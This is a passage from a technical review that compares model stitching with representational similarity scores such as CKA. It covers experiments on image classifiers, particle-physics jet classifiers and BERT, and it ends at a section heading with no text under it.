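Insulla and colleagues also consider the case where only a linear output layer follows the cut. A linear stitching layer followed by a linear output is itself a linear readout of the sender. Under their assumptions, the best stitched network therefore has the same loss as the best linear readout, however different the two layers are, and a similarity score adds no information about that loss.

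### Evidence from 12,459 pairs of layers

Almudévar and Ortega tested their claims on 58 image classifiers with 14 architectures. These included fully connected networks, small convolutional networks and three ResNets trained on ImageNet. The other datasets were CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet and the digit datasets MNIST and SVHN. They stitched fully connected networks only to each other and convolutional networks only to each other, which gave 12,459 pairs of layers.

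They used three families of stitching layer. The first allowed any affine map, the second allowed only rotations and reflections with one overall scaling factor, and the third allowed only rotations and reflections. For stitching, they enforced the last two restrictions with a penalty during training, so the trained layers met them only approximately.

In all three families, the chance of a relative accuracy above 0.95 approached 1 as the reconstruction score approached 1. Many pairs with low reconstruction scores also had a relative accuracy above 0.95. The difference between the two directions of a stitch was small for many pairs but large for many others.

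These results support the theory, but they are weaker evidence about trained networks in general than one might expect from the number of pairs. The total is exactly what pairing each model with every model trained on the same dataset, including itself, would give. If the pairs were chosen that way, about a quarter of the comparisons are within a single model, and 353 compare a layer with itself. Those 353 match perfectly by construction and would help push the curve towards 1 at its right-hand end.

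A relative accuracy of 0.95 is also a lenient standard for a good stitch. If the receiver classifies 95% of images correctly, a stitched network with 90.3% accuracy passes, even though it makes almost twice as many mistakes. Relative accuracy depends on the task too. In CIFAR-100 tests that used the same early layers, it was consistently higher for sorting images into 20 broad groups than for distinguishing all 100 classes, with rare exceptions among pairs that were already very similar.

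The curve uses the reconstruction score, not CKA. To link the two, Almudévar and Ortega compared standard scores with the reconstruction score for rotations and scaling. Agreement ($R^2$) was 0.937 for CKA, 0.912 for RSA and 0.650 for SVCCA. They suggest that SVCCA agrees less because it completely discards small components, including some that the reconstruction can use.

The high $R^2$ means that CKA tracks another measure of geometry, not that it predicts 93.7% of the variation in stitching accuracy. Almudévar and Ortega also made this comparison only for fully connected networks, leaving out the convolutional ones because CKA and 1×1 convolutions treat positions differently. All the networks in the study learned from labelled images, and none was a transformer. So there is good evidence that nearly perfect reconstruction goes with a good stitch in these networks, but only indirect evidence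 that high CKA does.

### Choosing where to stitch

Engineers who build new networks from parts of old ones have tested similarity scores more directly. Two 100-layer networks can be joined in about 10,000 ways, and trying them all would take a lot of compute. A score that identified the good ones in advance would avoid most of that work.

Teerapittayanon, Comiter and colleagues (2023), in *StitchNet*, used CKA to choose which pieces of networks to stitch together. They cut five ImageNet networks into 48 fragments and assembled new networks to tell cats from dogs, fitting each joint by least squares without any training on the task. They scored each network by multiplying the CKA values at all its joints, and abandoned it if the score fell to 0.5 or below. Of the 89 resulting networks, those that scored above 0.9 were highly accurate. The best reached 95%, compared with 85% for the best of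 the original networks, which had been trained on 1,000 classes rather than on this task. Some networks with low scores were also accurate.

This is encouraging for CKA, but telling cats from dogs is an easy test for fragments of networks that could already recognize many breeds of both. The selection also used only 32 images. With so few inputs, ordinary CKA can be high by chance. The formula for unrelated random layers gives 0.94 when the layers have 512 neurons. Real layers have fewer effective dimensions, so the bias should be smaller, but it would not be safe to use 0.9 as a threshold elsewhere.

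*ReStNet* found that cuts with higher CKA tended to work better, so it picks the pair of layers with the highest CKA that fits a parameter limit. Depth may partly explain this pattern. *Deep Model Reassembly* (2022) found that the position of a joint substantially affects performance, and that different image networks have highly similar representations at the same stage. Choosing the highest CKA may therefore often mean joining layers at similar depths, which a simple rule could also do.

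The least favourable results for CKA come from Sanyal, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *KLAS*. They joined Swin transformers, a family of image networks in several sizes, to get a range of trade-offs between accuracy and amount of computation. Their method trains a linear probe after every block to predict the image's class. It then compares the probes' predicted probabilities for the sender's block and the receiver's block using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. It divides the result by how much the receiver's next block normally changes the predictions, on the theory that a block that changes them a lot can also compensate for a mismatch.

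They compared this score with CKA and several alternatives. They counted how many stitches each method recovered from a reference set joining the smallest Swin network to the largest, and measured the area under the curve of accuracy against compute for the stitches each method selected. The table also gives the correlation between each score and the accuracy lost by stitching.

| Method | Reference stitches recovered | Area under the curve | Correlation with lost accuracy |
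|---|---|---|---|
| KLAS | 88.9% | 0.895 | 0.84 |
| SN-Net (fixed rules for matching blocks) | 61.1% | 0.835 | – |
| CKA | 5.5% | 0.812 | 0.28 |
| Cross-entropy of the sender's probe | 22.2% | 0.802 | – |
| Direct matching error | 33.3% | 0.764 | – |
| Squared difference between activations | 27.8% | 0.756 | 0.42 |
| CKA within each class, then averaged | – | – | 0.51 |

CKA recovered only 5.5% of the reference set, but that is the least informative figure in the table. The reference set came from applying SN-Net's matching rules to this pair of networks. It worked well as a set, but the stitches outside it are not necessarily bad. All the percentages are close to multiples of one eighteenth, so the set may have had only 18 members, of which CKA found one. On the area under the curve, CKA was behind KLAS and SN-Net but ahead of the other three measures, all of which had recovered more of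 the reference set.

The correlation of 0.28 is stronger evidence against CKA. Higher CKA should mean less lost accuracy, which would make the correlation negative, so Sanyal and colleagues presumably reversed its sign or turned CKA into a distance. Either way, CKA accounts for about 8% of the variation in lost accuracy, compared with about 70% for the KLAS score.

Labels seem to explain much of the difference. When Sanyal and colleagues retrained the probes on shuffled labels, their score's correlation fell from 0.84 to 0.19, below that of CKA. Computing CKA separately for each class, which uses some label information, raised CKA's correlation from 0.28 to 0.51. A score based on the classes each layer supports is already partly a functional measure, so its success doesn't show that a better geometric score would have done as well.

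All the stitched networks were fine-tuned for 50 epochs before the accuracy test. The paper describes this in some places as fine-tuning the whole stitched network and in others as fine-tuning only the stitching layers. If the original layers also changed, the accuracies partly reflect how well the parts could adapt to each other, and are weaker evidence about stitching frozen layers.

The results for CKA may differ because the studies considered different candidate joints. *StitchNet* drew on fragments from five different architectures, where many joints would be very bad. Sanyal and colleagues considered only joints within the same stage of closely related networks, where most candidates are reasonable and therefore harder for CKA to tell apart. If so, CKA is useful for excluding very bad joints but not for choosing the best of several good ones. *StitchNet* recommends it mainly for excluding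 bad joints, which are the most common kind.

### Observed failures

The best-documented case of high CKA with a poor stitch comes from particle physics. In *What the Primary Lund Plane Omits*, Rai and Ganguly (2026) compared two transformers that classify jets, the sprays of particles from high-energy collisions, as either produced by top quarks or ordinary background. The receiver, ParT, processes every particle in the jet. The sender has the same architecture but a simplified input, the primary Lund plane, which follows only the main branch each time the jet splits. An average background jet has 43 particles but only 13 such splittings.

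CKA between the two networks rose from 0.76 to 0.93 with depth. When each network is set to accept half of the top-quark jets, the intact ParT wrongly accepts one background jet in 291. With the simplified sender in front, ParT accepted more than twice as many, one in 128 to 136, depending on where the networks were joined. The sender's own network accepts one in 136, so ParT's late layers could use what the sender provided but couldn't recover information missing from the sender's input.

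In the other direction, ParT's early layers made the simplified network much better. At the deepest cut, the stitched network accepted about one background jet in 266, compared with one in 136 for the intact receiver. This pair of layers has a single CKA value, even though stitching failed in one direction and clearly improved the network in the other. The ResNets of different widths, with a CKA between 0.7 and 0.9, were a milder example of this.

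The failure is convincing only at the deeper cuts. Rai and Ganguly compress each jet into a single vector before stitching, which loses information in the early layers. Even ParT stitched to itself kept only 29% of its background rejection (the 291 in "one in 291") at the first cut, or about 84, which is lower than the simplified sender's result there. At the fifth cut it kept 93%, or about 269, compared with 136 for the simplified sender, so the compression can't explain that gap.

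Whether this counts as a failed stitch depends on the performance measure. The area under the ROC curve, which averages over all acceptance thresholds, stayed within 1% of the intact ParT's value at every cut. The problem is confined to about 0.6% of background jets, which the simplified input makes hard to distinguish from top quarks. Such a small group also has little effect on CKA unless its activations are unusually large. When Rai and Ganguly gave the simplified network the full tree of splittings, its background rejection rose from 136 to 248, which supports their conclusion that the simplified input left something out.

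Other evidence is less direct. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* used images altered so that the sender represents them the same way as the originals. On these images, CKA could differ significantly from the similarity that stitching indicated. Csiszárik and colleagues cite work by Mirzadeh and colleagues on continual learning, in which a network learns several tasks one after another. CKA stayed constant while accuracy on the earlier tasks dropped drastically. However, that work did not test stitching, and a new stitching layer might have restored some of the accuracy.

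Some stitches fail because of how the experimenter fitted the stitching layer, even though the two layers are compatible. Csiszárik and colleagues point out that one can't fit a stitching layer by maximising CKA, because any rotation of its output leaves CKA unchanged, but most rotations would make the activations useless to the receiver's late layers. Fitting the activations avoids this problem but may not be enough. In *Model Stitching*, Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023) couldn't get high accuracy from stitching layers trained to reproduce the receiver's activations, even after 30 epochs. Four epochs of training on the task gave accuracies near 90% for many of the same pairs of layers. Hernandez and colleagues suggest that only a few directions matter for the task.

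## Can a successful stitch overstate similarity?

When two layers stitch well but have a low CKA, the stitch may overstate their similarity. Bansal and colleagues took such stitches as a sign that good networks learn similar representations. But task loss matching trains the stitching layer only to produce correct answers, and it may do so by giving the receiver activations quite unlike its usual ones. Balogh and Jelasity, in *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*, argue that this happens often, and that a good stitch can therefore make very different layers look alike.

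### Finding the matching layer

They trained ten ResNet-18s and ten small vision transformers (ViT-Tiny) on CIFAR-10, varying only the seed within each group. A ResNet-18 can be cut after any of its eight blocks, and a ViT-Tiny after any of its twelve. For the layer at each cut, they used several measures to find the most similar layer, first in the same network and then in another of the same design. The right answer in the same network is the layer itself, and in the other network they counted the layer at the same depth as right. Kornblith and colleagues had used the second test to argue for CKA.

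Task loss matching measured similarity by relative accuracy. Each stitching layer started from the direct matching solution for 100 images and then trained on the task for 30 epochs. Direct matching has two rows in the table because it can be judged by the remaining distance between the activations or by the accuracy of the stitched network.

| Measure | Within one ResNet | Within one ViT | Between ResNets | Between ViTs |
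|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 100% | 100% | 96.11% | 34.81% |
| Direct matching, by distance | 100% | 100% | 92.50% | 25.19% |
| Direct matching, by accuracy | 100% | 100% | 66.39% | 11.85% |
| Task loss matching | 63.75% | 24.17% | 35.28% | 10.00% |
| Procrustes distance | 100% | 100% | 19.17% | 18.33% |
| PWCCA | 100% | 100% | 12.50% | 8.33% |
| Guessing | 12.5% | 8.3% | 12.5% | 8.3% |

The strongest evidence against task loss matching comes from comparing layers within one network. In 29 of 80 cases for the ResNets and 91 of 120 for the transformers, it rated a different layer as more similar to a given layer than that layer was to itself. None of the other measures made this mistake.

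The results between networks are less clear-cut. CKA was much better than task loss matching for ResNets, but PWCCA and the Procrustes distance were worse. PWCCA's scores are exactly one in eight and one in twelve, which is what a measure would get by always choosing the same layer. All the measures did badly on transformers, where even CKA was wrong about two thirds of the time. The measures were also applied to slightly different data. For CKA, Balogh and Jelasity flattened each image's whole grid into one row, while for PWCCA and Procrustes they treated each position as a separate row and averaged over positions when the two grids differed in size.

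### Activations the receiver never normally sees

Balogh and Jelasity suspected that the task-trained stitching layers were sending the receiver out-of-distribution activations, unlike any that its own early layers produce. If so, the receiver would still give the right answers, but not because the sender's representation resembled its own.

To test this, they trained a separate detector network for every layer of interest. A detector takes the layer's activations as input and learns to classify the images they came from. Its scores for the ten classes then give each set of activations $a$ an energy:

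$$E(a) = -\log\sum_{c=1}^{10} e^{s_c(a)},$$

where $s_c(a)$ is the detector's raw score for class $c$. If one class scores 10 and the others 0, the energy is about −10. If all ten score 1, it is about −3.3. Low energy therefore goes with a strong response to at least one class. Further training pushed the energy below −25 for the layer's normal activations and above −7 for its activations on a large collection of unrelated images.

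They then compared the energies of stitched and normal activations using the area under the ROC curve. This area is the probability that a randomly chosen stitched activation has a higher energy than a randomly chosen normal one. A value of 0.5 means that the detector separates them no better than chance, and 1 means that it separates them completely.

With task loss matching, the separation was complete or nearly complete for most pairs of layers, even though the stitched networks were usually very accurate. The exceptions were early layers stitched to themselves or to their counterparts in another network. Some layers received abnormal activations even when stitched to themselves, although the stitching layer had started as the identity map, which would have left the activations unchanged. With direct matching, only stitched networks that performed badly had abnormal activations.

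The same thing happened in a ResNet without pooling layers, where every grid had the same size, and in the transformers, whose layers all have the same shape. So the shrinking or enlarging of the grid needed to stitch distant layers of an ordinary ResNet can't be the whole explanation. Task loss matching also gave high similarity between distant layers of a transformer trained on ImageNet, after the stitching layer had trained for only five epochs.

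This is good evidence that training on the task makes the stitching layer produce abnormal activations, because the starting point passed the test within each network and both the mistakes and the abnormal activations appeared after training. It is weaker evidence that the abnormal activations cause the mistakes. A detector may also pick up differences that don't affect the receiver's late layers. One could settle this by training the stitching layer on the task while penalising high energy, and checking whether distant layers still stitched.

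The result makes the earlier evidence on networks with different seeds harder to interpret. At early layers, task-trained stitches produce fairly normal activations, but success there is weak evidence of similarity because the early layers of an untrained network also stitch well. Stitching at late layers is a harder test of the sender, but the receiver is more likely to get abnormal activations there.

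However, even a stitching layer that produces abnormal activations can't recover information that the sender has discarded. Balogh and Jelasity accept that task loss matching can still provide evidence that two layers are not functionally similar. If a stitching layer with no restriction on its activations can't make the receiver work, one limited to ordinary activations is unlikely to do better, provided the training didn't fail.

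### Can several layers serve equally well?

The layer-matching test assumes that each layer has one best match, at the same depth. This is reasonable for a measure of what a layer represents, but stitching tests whether the receiving network can use a layer's output, and the outputs of several layers may work equally well. Suppose that the fifth block of a network has already separated the classes and the remaining blocks only sharpen the separation. A stitching layer might then connect any of the last four blocks to the same receiver with no loss of accuracy, so the test could not identify one of them as the best match.

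Small differences could easily decide such a choice. The ResNets were about 93.6% accurate on 10,000 test images, with a standard error of about 0.24 percentage points. The percentages in the table count only which layer came first, so losing by a tenth of a point counts the same as losing by ten points. The heat maps of relative accuracy show many distant layers scoring about as high as the layer itself. This pattern fits the explanation and supports Balogh and Jelasity's complaint that relative accuracy barely distinguishes between layers that do different work.

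Hernandez and colleagues had already stitched every block of 16 small ResNet designs into every block of the others. They found that accuracy was high whenever the sender's block was at least as deep as the receiver's, relative to the length of each network. They suggested that deep layers might keep all the information the receiver needs, or that the stitching layer might be "hacking" the receiver with unrealistic activations. A numerical test of the second idea was inconclusive.

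Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2025), in *Model Stitching by Functional Latent Alignment*, looked for a way to decide between these explanations. They fitted the stitching layer without labels or outputs, by making the receiver's activations look normal at the cut and at every later layer up to the last one before the output:

$$\min_S\;\frac{1}{k-j+1}\sum_{l=j}^{k}\frac{\lVert \hat Z_l - Z_l\rVert_F}{\lVert Z_l\rVert_F}.$$

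The cut is at layer $j$ of the receiver, and $k$ is the last layer before the output. $Z_l$ and $\hat Z_l$ are the activations at layer $l$ of the intact receiver and the stitched network, respectively. The first term alone amounts to direct matching, apart from scale. The later terms make the stitching layer's training put more weight on differences that grow as they pass through the receiver and less on those that disappear.

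With this method, deep layers still stitched well into much earlier ones, but early layers stitched badly into deep ones. This pattern grew stronger as Athanasiadis and colleagues added more of the later layers to the sum. They concluded that the pattern reflects how the networks work and is not just an effect of training on the labels.

That conclusion is slightly too strong, because the last layers of a classifier already group images largely by class. Matching those layers gives the stitching layer much of the information that the labels would. Still, the result makes it hard to dismiss every stitch between distant layers as an artifact.

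Averaging the stitching accuracies of the two directions also removes much of the problem with finding the same layer. When Athanasiadis and colleagues did this for a network stitched to itself, they identified the corresponding layers accurately. The average is low for a deep layer and an early one because the early layer usually can't replace the deep one, even if the deep one can replace it. Almudévar and Ortega require good stitches in both directions for the same reason.

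### Direct matching as a compromise

Balogh and Jelasity recommend direct matching because it takes both geometry and function into account. It fits the stitch to reproduce the receiver's usual activations, so the stitch is unlikely to produce strange ones, and researchers can still test whether the stitched network works.

Later in their paper, they compare direct matching with the similarity scores on two functional tests devised by Ding and colleagues. Both tests measure behaviour by the accuracy of a linear probe. The sensitivity test removes more and more principal components from a layer and checks whether a measure reports a greater distance when probe accuracy falls. The specificity test compares layers at different depths in networks with different seeds and checks whether larger distances go with larger gaps in probe accuracy.

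They ran both tests on ResNet-18s and small vision transformers trained on CIFAR-10, SVHN and ImageNet. The table gives the lowest and highest rank correlation across the six combinations of architecture and dataset. A correlation of 1 means that ranking the comparisons by distance gives exactly the same order as ranking them by the gap in probe accuracy.

| Measure | Sensitivity test | Specificity test |
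|---|---|---|
| Direct matching, by accuracy | 0.86 to 0.92 | 0.89 to 0.98 |
| Linear CKA | 0.63 to 0.90 | 0.86 to 0.99 |
| PWCCA | 0.78 to 0.95 | 0.42 to 0.91 |
| Procrustes distance | 0.72 to 0.86 | Not significant to 0.99 |
| Direct matching, by distance | 0.75 to 0.91 | Not significant to 0.98 |

Direct matching judged by accuracy had the highest correlation in six of the twelve comparisons and was never far behind. CKA did well on specificity but was less reliable on sensitivity, and PWCCA had the opposite weakness. (For one layer of the SVHN ResNets, four of the five sensitivity figures are identical, p-values included, to specificity figures for the CIFAR-10 transformers. This looks like a copying error, so the SVHN averages are less certain than the others.)

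These tests don't include task loss matching, so they show that direct matching is a good alternative to CKA and CCA, but not that it follows behaviour better than task loss matching does. Direct matching also has an advantage over the scores, because both its result and the standard it is tested against are accuracies. Its two versions perform very differently. The one judged by distance is nearly as good as CKA at finding matching ResNet layers, while the one judged by accuracy is much better on the specificity test for transformers.

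Direct matching can also miss a stitch that would have worked, as it did at several layers in experiments by Csiszárik and colleagues. Part of its poor performance comes from how researchers fit it. The layer-matching experiments used only 100 images to fit it and didn't update the averages that batch normalisation layers keep to rescale their inputs. Athanasiadis and colleagues found that direct matching performed better when they fitted the stitching layer on the full training set and updated those averages.

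A failed direct match therefore doesn't show that two layers are incompatible, but a successful one is more convincing than a successful task-trained stitch. Among the earlier examples of low CKA, this objection applies to the results of Bansal and colleagues, who trained their stitching layers on the task. It doesn't apply to the stitch from Pythia into RWKV, which Kotama and colleagues made successfully without task training despite very low CKA.

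This may not matter to engineers who want to build a better network, since unusual activations are a problem for them only if they make the network unreliable on new inputs. *Revisiting Model Stitching In the Foundation Model Era* describes stitched vision models that outperform both of the models they came from. Balogh and Jelasity warn that such successes don't have to come from similar representations.

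### The same answer from different evidence

A stitch can also succeed when the two networks respond to entirely different things. In *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025) trained a receiver on grey handwritten digits and a sender on plain patches in ten colours. They trained a stitching layer on the colour patches, assigning each colour to one of the receiver's ten outputs. The stitched network was 100% accurate on the colours at every cut, while the intact receiver was 99.0% accurate on digits.

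They also replaced the sender with clustered random noise. For each class, they drew a random vector the size of the receiver's activations and made thousands of slightly different copies of it. A stitching layer connected this noise to a digit classifier with no loss of accuracy. With 1,000 clusters and a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, accuracy was only 4% to 5% at the two earliest cuts, but 97% at the third and 100% after that. The intact network gets 76% on real photographs.

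In another experiment, they cut a digit classifier in two and stitched it back together, but shifted every label by one, so that the correct answer for a picture of a 7 was 8. The stitched network learned the shifted labels well when the cut was at a later layer. The sender and receiver were the same network, yet the receiver's late layers were now treating 7s as 8s.

Smith and colleagues think these stitches work because the sender's activations form well-separated clusters, and the stitching layer only has to move each cluster to a place that the receiver assigns to the right class. In support of this, they found that increasing the radius of the noise clusters from 0.5 to 1 reduced the accuracy of a stitch into a digit classifier from 99.7% to 96.0%. Clustering also explains why some untrained senders stitched successfully. Plain colours remain easy to tell apart after passing through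 random layers, and a linear probe on an untrained ResNet-18 classified them perfectly.

These experiments differ from ordinary stitching because the stitching layer is trained on a task that the receiver never learned. Smith and colleagues did this deliberately. In their more conventional experiment, each digit always had the same background colour, and a sender trained to recognise colours stitched well into a receiver trained to recognise digits. The sender might still have passed on the shapes of the digits, even if it didn't use them, so Smith and colleagues ruled this out by removing the digits.

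The late layers of a classifier can act as a fixed but reusable readout for clusters. A stitch that succeeds on one classification task is therefore good evidence that the sender separates the classes, but weak evidence of how it does so. This matters if one network relies on a shortcut, such as background colour, that will fail in real use.

The conventional experiment also casts doubt on using negative stitching penalties to rank networks, because two networks each improved with the other's early layers, and these results suggest opposite rankings. On images with matching colours and digits, the digit network's accuracy rose from 97.8% to 99.9% with early layers from the network trained on plain patches. The patch network's accuracy rose from 68.6% to 98.5% with early layers from the digit network. Stitching the digit network to itself also raised its accuracy, to 99.5%.

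A likely reason is that only the stitching layer had trained on images where colour and digit always went together. If so, part of the improvement came from the stitching layer, not the sender. Comparing a stitched network with the receiver stitched to itself, instead of with the intact receiver, would remove some of this advantage.

Smith and colleagues did not compute CKA or SVCCA, so their results don't show that a similarity score would have done better. They suspect that other measures have similar problems, and cite Dujmović and colleagues, who argue that RSA can't distinguish between networks that encode different features.

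A small calculation suggests that CKA could make the same mistake. Suppose that two networks sort the same images into the same ten classes, one by colour and the other by shape. In each layer, half of the variance separates ten equally spaced class centres. The other half is spread evenly over 100 dimensions that are unrelated to anything in the other layer. Ten equally spaced centres span nine dimensions, so if each half has a total variance of 1,

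$$\mathrm{CKA}=\frac{9\times(1/9)^2}{9\times(1/9)^2+100\times(1/100)^2}=\frac{0.111}{0.121}\approx 0.92.$$

The networks share only their answers, but CKA is still high because the class centres occupy a few high-variance dimensions. Mean CCA is 9/109, or 0.08. At deep layers, where classifiers tend to cluster images by class, a high CKA may therefore be no better evidence than a good stitch that two networks rely on the same cues.

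*Model Alignment Search* reports something similar for small recurrent networks that count symbols. A rank-2 stitching layer, which can pass on only two dimensions, transferred behaviour almost perfectly between networks with different seeds. The paper's own method needed about four dimensions. It exchanges only the parts of the activations that affect behaviour, and the exchange has to work in both directions and within each network.

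Stitching is easier because it replaces all of the receiver's activations at the cut. For each correct action, it needs only one pattern of activations that produces that action, and it can leave out the other variation normally present in the receiver. It can also use parts of the sender's activations that have no effect on the sender's own behaviour. So a successful stitch doesn't establish that the two networks compute the answer in the same way.

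CKA and RSA were not reliable in that study either. They may have overestimated the similarity between the hidden states of a recurrent network and a transformer, since exchanging those states transferred little behaviour. Earlier work had found that the transformer recomputes the count at every step, whereas the recurrent network carries it forward.

### Images the sender cannot tell apart

Athanasiadis and colleagues also found that training a stitching layer on the task can give the stitched network abilities that neither original has. They used adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly to make a network misclassify them. Two ordinary ResNet-18s, each about 94% accurate on normal images, got every adversarial example wrong. Training the stitching layer only on adversarial examples gave the stitched network some resistance to them but made it less accurate on normal images.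 Direct matching and the method that also matches later layers did not create this apparent robustness.

Small coloured or noisy squares had a similar effect. When the researchers marked the stitching layer's training images with squares that indicated the class, task-trained stitching layers learned to rely on them, although neither network had been trained on images with such squares. The label-free methods were less vulnerable but not immune, especially when the two networks had been trained on different tasks.

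*Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, a 2026 revision of the paper under a new title, proposes a more fundamental change. Ordinary stitching tests whether the sender's representation is good enough for the receiver. The revised method also tests whether the two networks ignore the same differences between images.

The procedure starts with a real training image and an image of random noise. Over 200 steps, it adjusts the noise until the sender's activations at the cut are almost the same for both images, although the two may look completely different to a person. It repeats this for the whole training set, then fits the stitching layer on the constructed images, using the receiver's own activations or outputs for those images as the target.

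Suppose the sender relies only on colour and the receiver on shape. A constructed image may have the same colours as the original but no recognisable shape, so the receiver responds to the two images very differently. A stitching layer that learns to reproduce the response to the constructed image will give the wrong result for the original, because the sender's activations are the same for both. If the receiver also relies only on colour, it responds to both images in the same way, so the same stitching layer can work for both.

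Training the stitch on the labels would defeat the purpose, because the constructed image keeps the original's label no matter how the receiver responds to it. Athanasiadis and colleagues confirmed that task loss matching behaved much as before when they used the constructed images.

They measured success by how closely the stitched network's outputs matched the intact receiver's on ordinary test images. If $g$ and $h$ are the two networks' lists of class probabilities for an image, their agreement is

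$$\frac{g^{\top}h}{\max\big(g^{\top}g,\;h^{\top}h\big)}.$$

The agreement is 1 when the receiver and the stitched network make identical predictions. If the receiver gives two classes probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and the stitched network reverses them, the agreement is 0.18/0.82, or about 0.22.

With ordinary stitching, networks that relied on different cues usually looked compatible, although direct matching gave low agreement at some layers. With the constructed images, agreement dropped more sharply for these networks, which one would expect to differ. The new method also largely stopped the stitching layer from exploiting cues that neither network had learned.

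Networks trained to resist adversarial examples were less similar to ordinary networks than standard stitching had suggested. Two of these robust networks agreed with each other more than any other pairing did, which standard stitching had not shown. The results were broadly similar for convolutional networks and vision transformers, on CIFAR-10 and on a 100-class selection from ImageNet.

This is probably the best available answer to the problem of different cues, but the constructed images can be very unlike any the networks will ever receive, so two networks may respond differently to them and still respond to the same features in real photographs. The images are also only approximately indistinguishable to the sender, and on the ImageNet selection the small remaining differences grew noticeably in later layers.

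The choice of target also matters. Using the receiver's outputs worked well for the small transformers, but with the larger ViT-Base it couldn't find a good stitching layer even between a network and itself, where a layer that left its input unchanged would have been enough. There is also no independent standard of similarity to judge the method against. Athanasiadis and colleagues rely partly on intuition about which networks should differ, and acknowledge that this prevents definite conclusions.

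They also compared CKA with the version of stitching that matches the receiver's later layers. Computing CKA on constructed test images revealed differences that ordinary CKA had missed, but the result could still be far from the stitching result.

An agreement of 0.5 and a CKA of 0.8 don't necessarily contradict each other, because they are on different scales. An experiment in the 2025 version is more informative because it tracks how each measure changes. It stitched an ordinary sender into a robust receiver at successively deeper cuts and compared their last layers before the output on adversarial examples. Functional similarity began to decline at the sixth cut. CKA was correctly lowest at the ninth cut, which was the last, but differences in CKA between cuts did not predict how well the layers could replace each other. The stitching layers in this comparison were trained without labels,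 so training on the task can't account for all of the disagreement between stitching and CKA.

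## How is a similarity score tested against behaviour?

CKA, CCA and the Procrustes distance often rank the same pairs of layers differently, and a few stitching experiments aren't enough to show which to trust. A functional benchmark tests the scores more systematically, by measuring some behaviour for each of a large set of representations and checking whether a score gives larger distances where the behaviour differs more. Ding and colleagues established this approach in 2021, using BERT language models and small ResNets.

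Researchers had usually defended a similarity score by listing the changes that shouldn't affect it. Ding and colleagues thought this left too much to intuition. They proposed treating a score as a test of whether two representations are essentially the same or differ in some important way. Such a test should respond to changes that matter (sensitivity) and not to those that don't (specificity).

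Both definitions need a standard for which changes matter, and the benchmark uses behaviour. Klabunde and colleagues justify this by pointing out that outputs, unlike activations, have a clear meaning. They add that if two networks give very different answers, their representations must differ at some layer, unless the final classification layer accounts for the whole difference. But networks that behave alike can still have different representations, so a score that puts them far apart may still be right about their geometry. Behaviour is therefore a better standard for sensitivity than for specificity.

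### Two preliminary tests

Ding and colleagues began with two simple tests on BERT base, which has 12 layers of 768 neurons. For the specificity test, they assumed that networks trained from different seeds are essentially the same, because their predictions on ordinary data are highly correlated. For five pairs of seeds, they measured the distance from every layer of one network to every layer of both networks.

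PWCCA failed this test. Under PWCCA, layer 7 of one network was further from layer 7 of the other than from any other layer of its own network, so changing the seed mattered more than moving from the middle of the network to either end. CKA did better. Under CKA, layer 7 was closer to the other network's layer 7 than to layers 4 and 10 of its own network. Procrustes was in between, with a change of depth producing a larger distance than a change of seed only when the layers were four or five apart.

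The sensitivity test deleted a layer's principal components, starting with the smallest, and measured the distance between what was left and the original. A linear probe, trained to classify sentences from film reviews as positive or negative, showed how much useful information the deletion had removed. The deletion counted as detectable once this distance exceeded the distance the same measure gave between two networks trained from different seeds. The table gives the results for the last layer, where the probe was 80% accurate before any deletion and guessing would give 50%.

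| Measure | Components deleted before the change was detectable | Probe accuracy by then |
|---|---|---|
| PWCCA | About 55% | 75% |
| Procrustes distance | About 85% | 70% |
| CKA | 97% | 63% |

CKA did not register a change until only about 23 of the 768 components remained. By then, the probe had lost more than half of its advantage over guessing. This fits the earlier explanation that the largest components dominate CKA.

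The two tests are linked because the distance between networks trained from different seeds sets the threshold for detection. A measure that exaggerates this distance therefore has a higher threshold to pass in the sensitivity test. PWCCA does exaggerate it, but was still the first to detect a change, and CKA was the last.

### Turning the tests into a ranking

The preliminary tests rely on a few plots and on the assumption that seeds don't matter. For a quantitative version, Ding and colleagues replaced the assumption with a measured behaviour $f$, such as probe accuracy, which gives one number for each representation. The procedure has four steps:

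1. Collect a set of representations that differ in some respect, such as depth or seed.
2. Choose one of them, $A$, as the reference. If $f$ is an accuracy, choose the most accurate.
3. For every representation $B$ in the set, compute the behaviour gap $|f(A)-f(B)|$ and the distance $d(A,B)$. For CKA and CCA, the distance is one minus the score.
4. Compute the rank correlation between the gaps and the distances.

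Suppose we have five representations from two seeds of one network and want to evaluate two distance measures.

| Representation | Probe accuracy | Gap from A (points) | Distance, first measure | Distance, second measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: layer 12, seed 1 | 90% | – | – | – |
| B: layer 12, seed 2 | 89% | 1 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| C: layer 10, seed 1 | 85% | 5 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| D: layer 6, seed 2 | 74% | 16 | 0.45 | 0.65 |
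| E: layer 3, seed 1 | 62% | 28 | 0.70 | 0.40 |

Ranked by behaviour gap from smallest to largest, the order is B, C, D, E. The first measure gives C, B, D, E, which swaps only the first two. Spearman's rank correlation turns this into a number by taking the difference $r_i$ between each item's two ranks:

$$\rho = 1-\frac{6\sum_i r_i^2}{n(n^2-1)} = 1-\frac{6\times(1+1+0+0)}{4\times 15} = 0.8.$$

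The second measure gives the order C, E, B, D. The rank differences are 2, 1, 1 and 2, so their squares add up to 10 and $\rho$ is 0. This measure orders the layers correctly within each seed, but it adds so much distance for a change of seed that the overall order is uncorrelated with behaviour. PWCCA had the same problem in the specificity test.

Kendall's $\tau$, the other rank correlation in the study, is based on how many pairs of items a measure puts in the right order. The first measure gets five of the six pairs right and one wrong, so $\tau$ is $(5-1)/6$, or 0.67. The second gets three right and three wrong, which gives 0. The example leaves out the comparison of A with itself, but including it would make almost no difference in a set of a hundred or more.

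A rank correlation uses only the order of the distances, so researchers can compare measures with different units without setting a threshold for a low score. But they can't use it to judge whether a CKA of 0.6 between two particular layers is low.

The choice of reference matters because the procedure compares every other representation with the reference and never compares those others with each other. A set of 120 representations has 7,140 pairs, of which the benchmark uses 119. Ding and colleagues chose the most accurate representation as the reference because less accurate ones may go wrong in different ways. Two poor networks could have the same accuracy and still be further from each other than either is from a good one. If one of them were the reference, a measure that captured these distances correctly would correlate poorly with differences in accuracy.

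### What the 2021 benchmarks found

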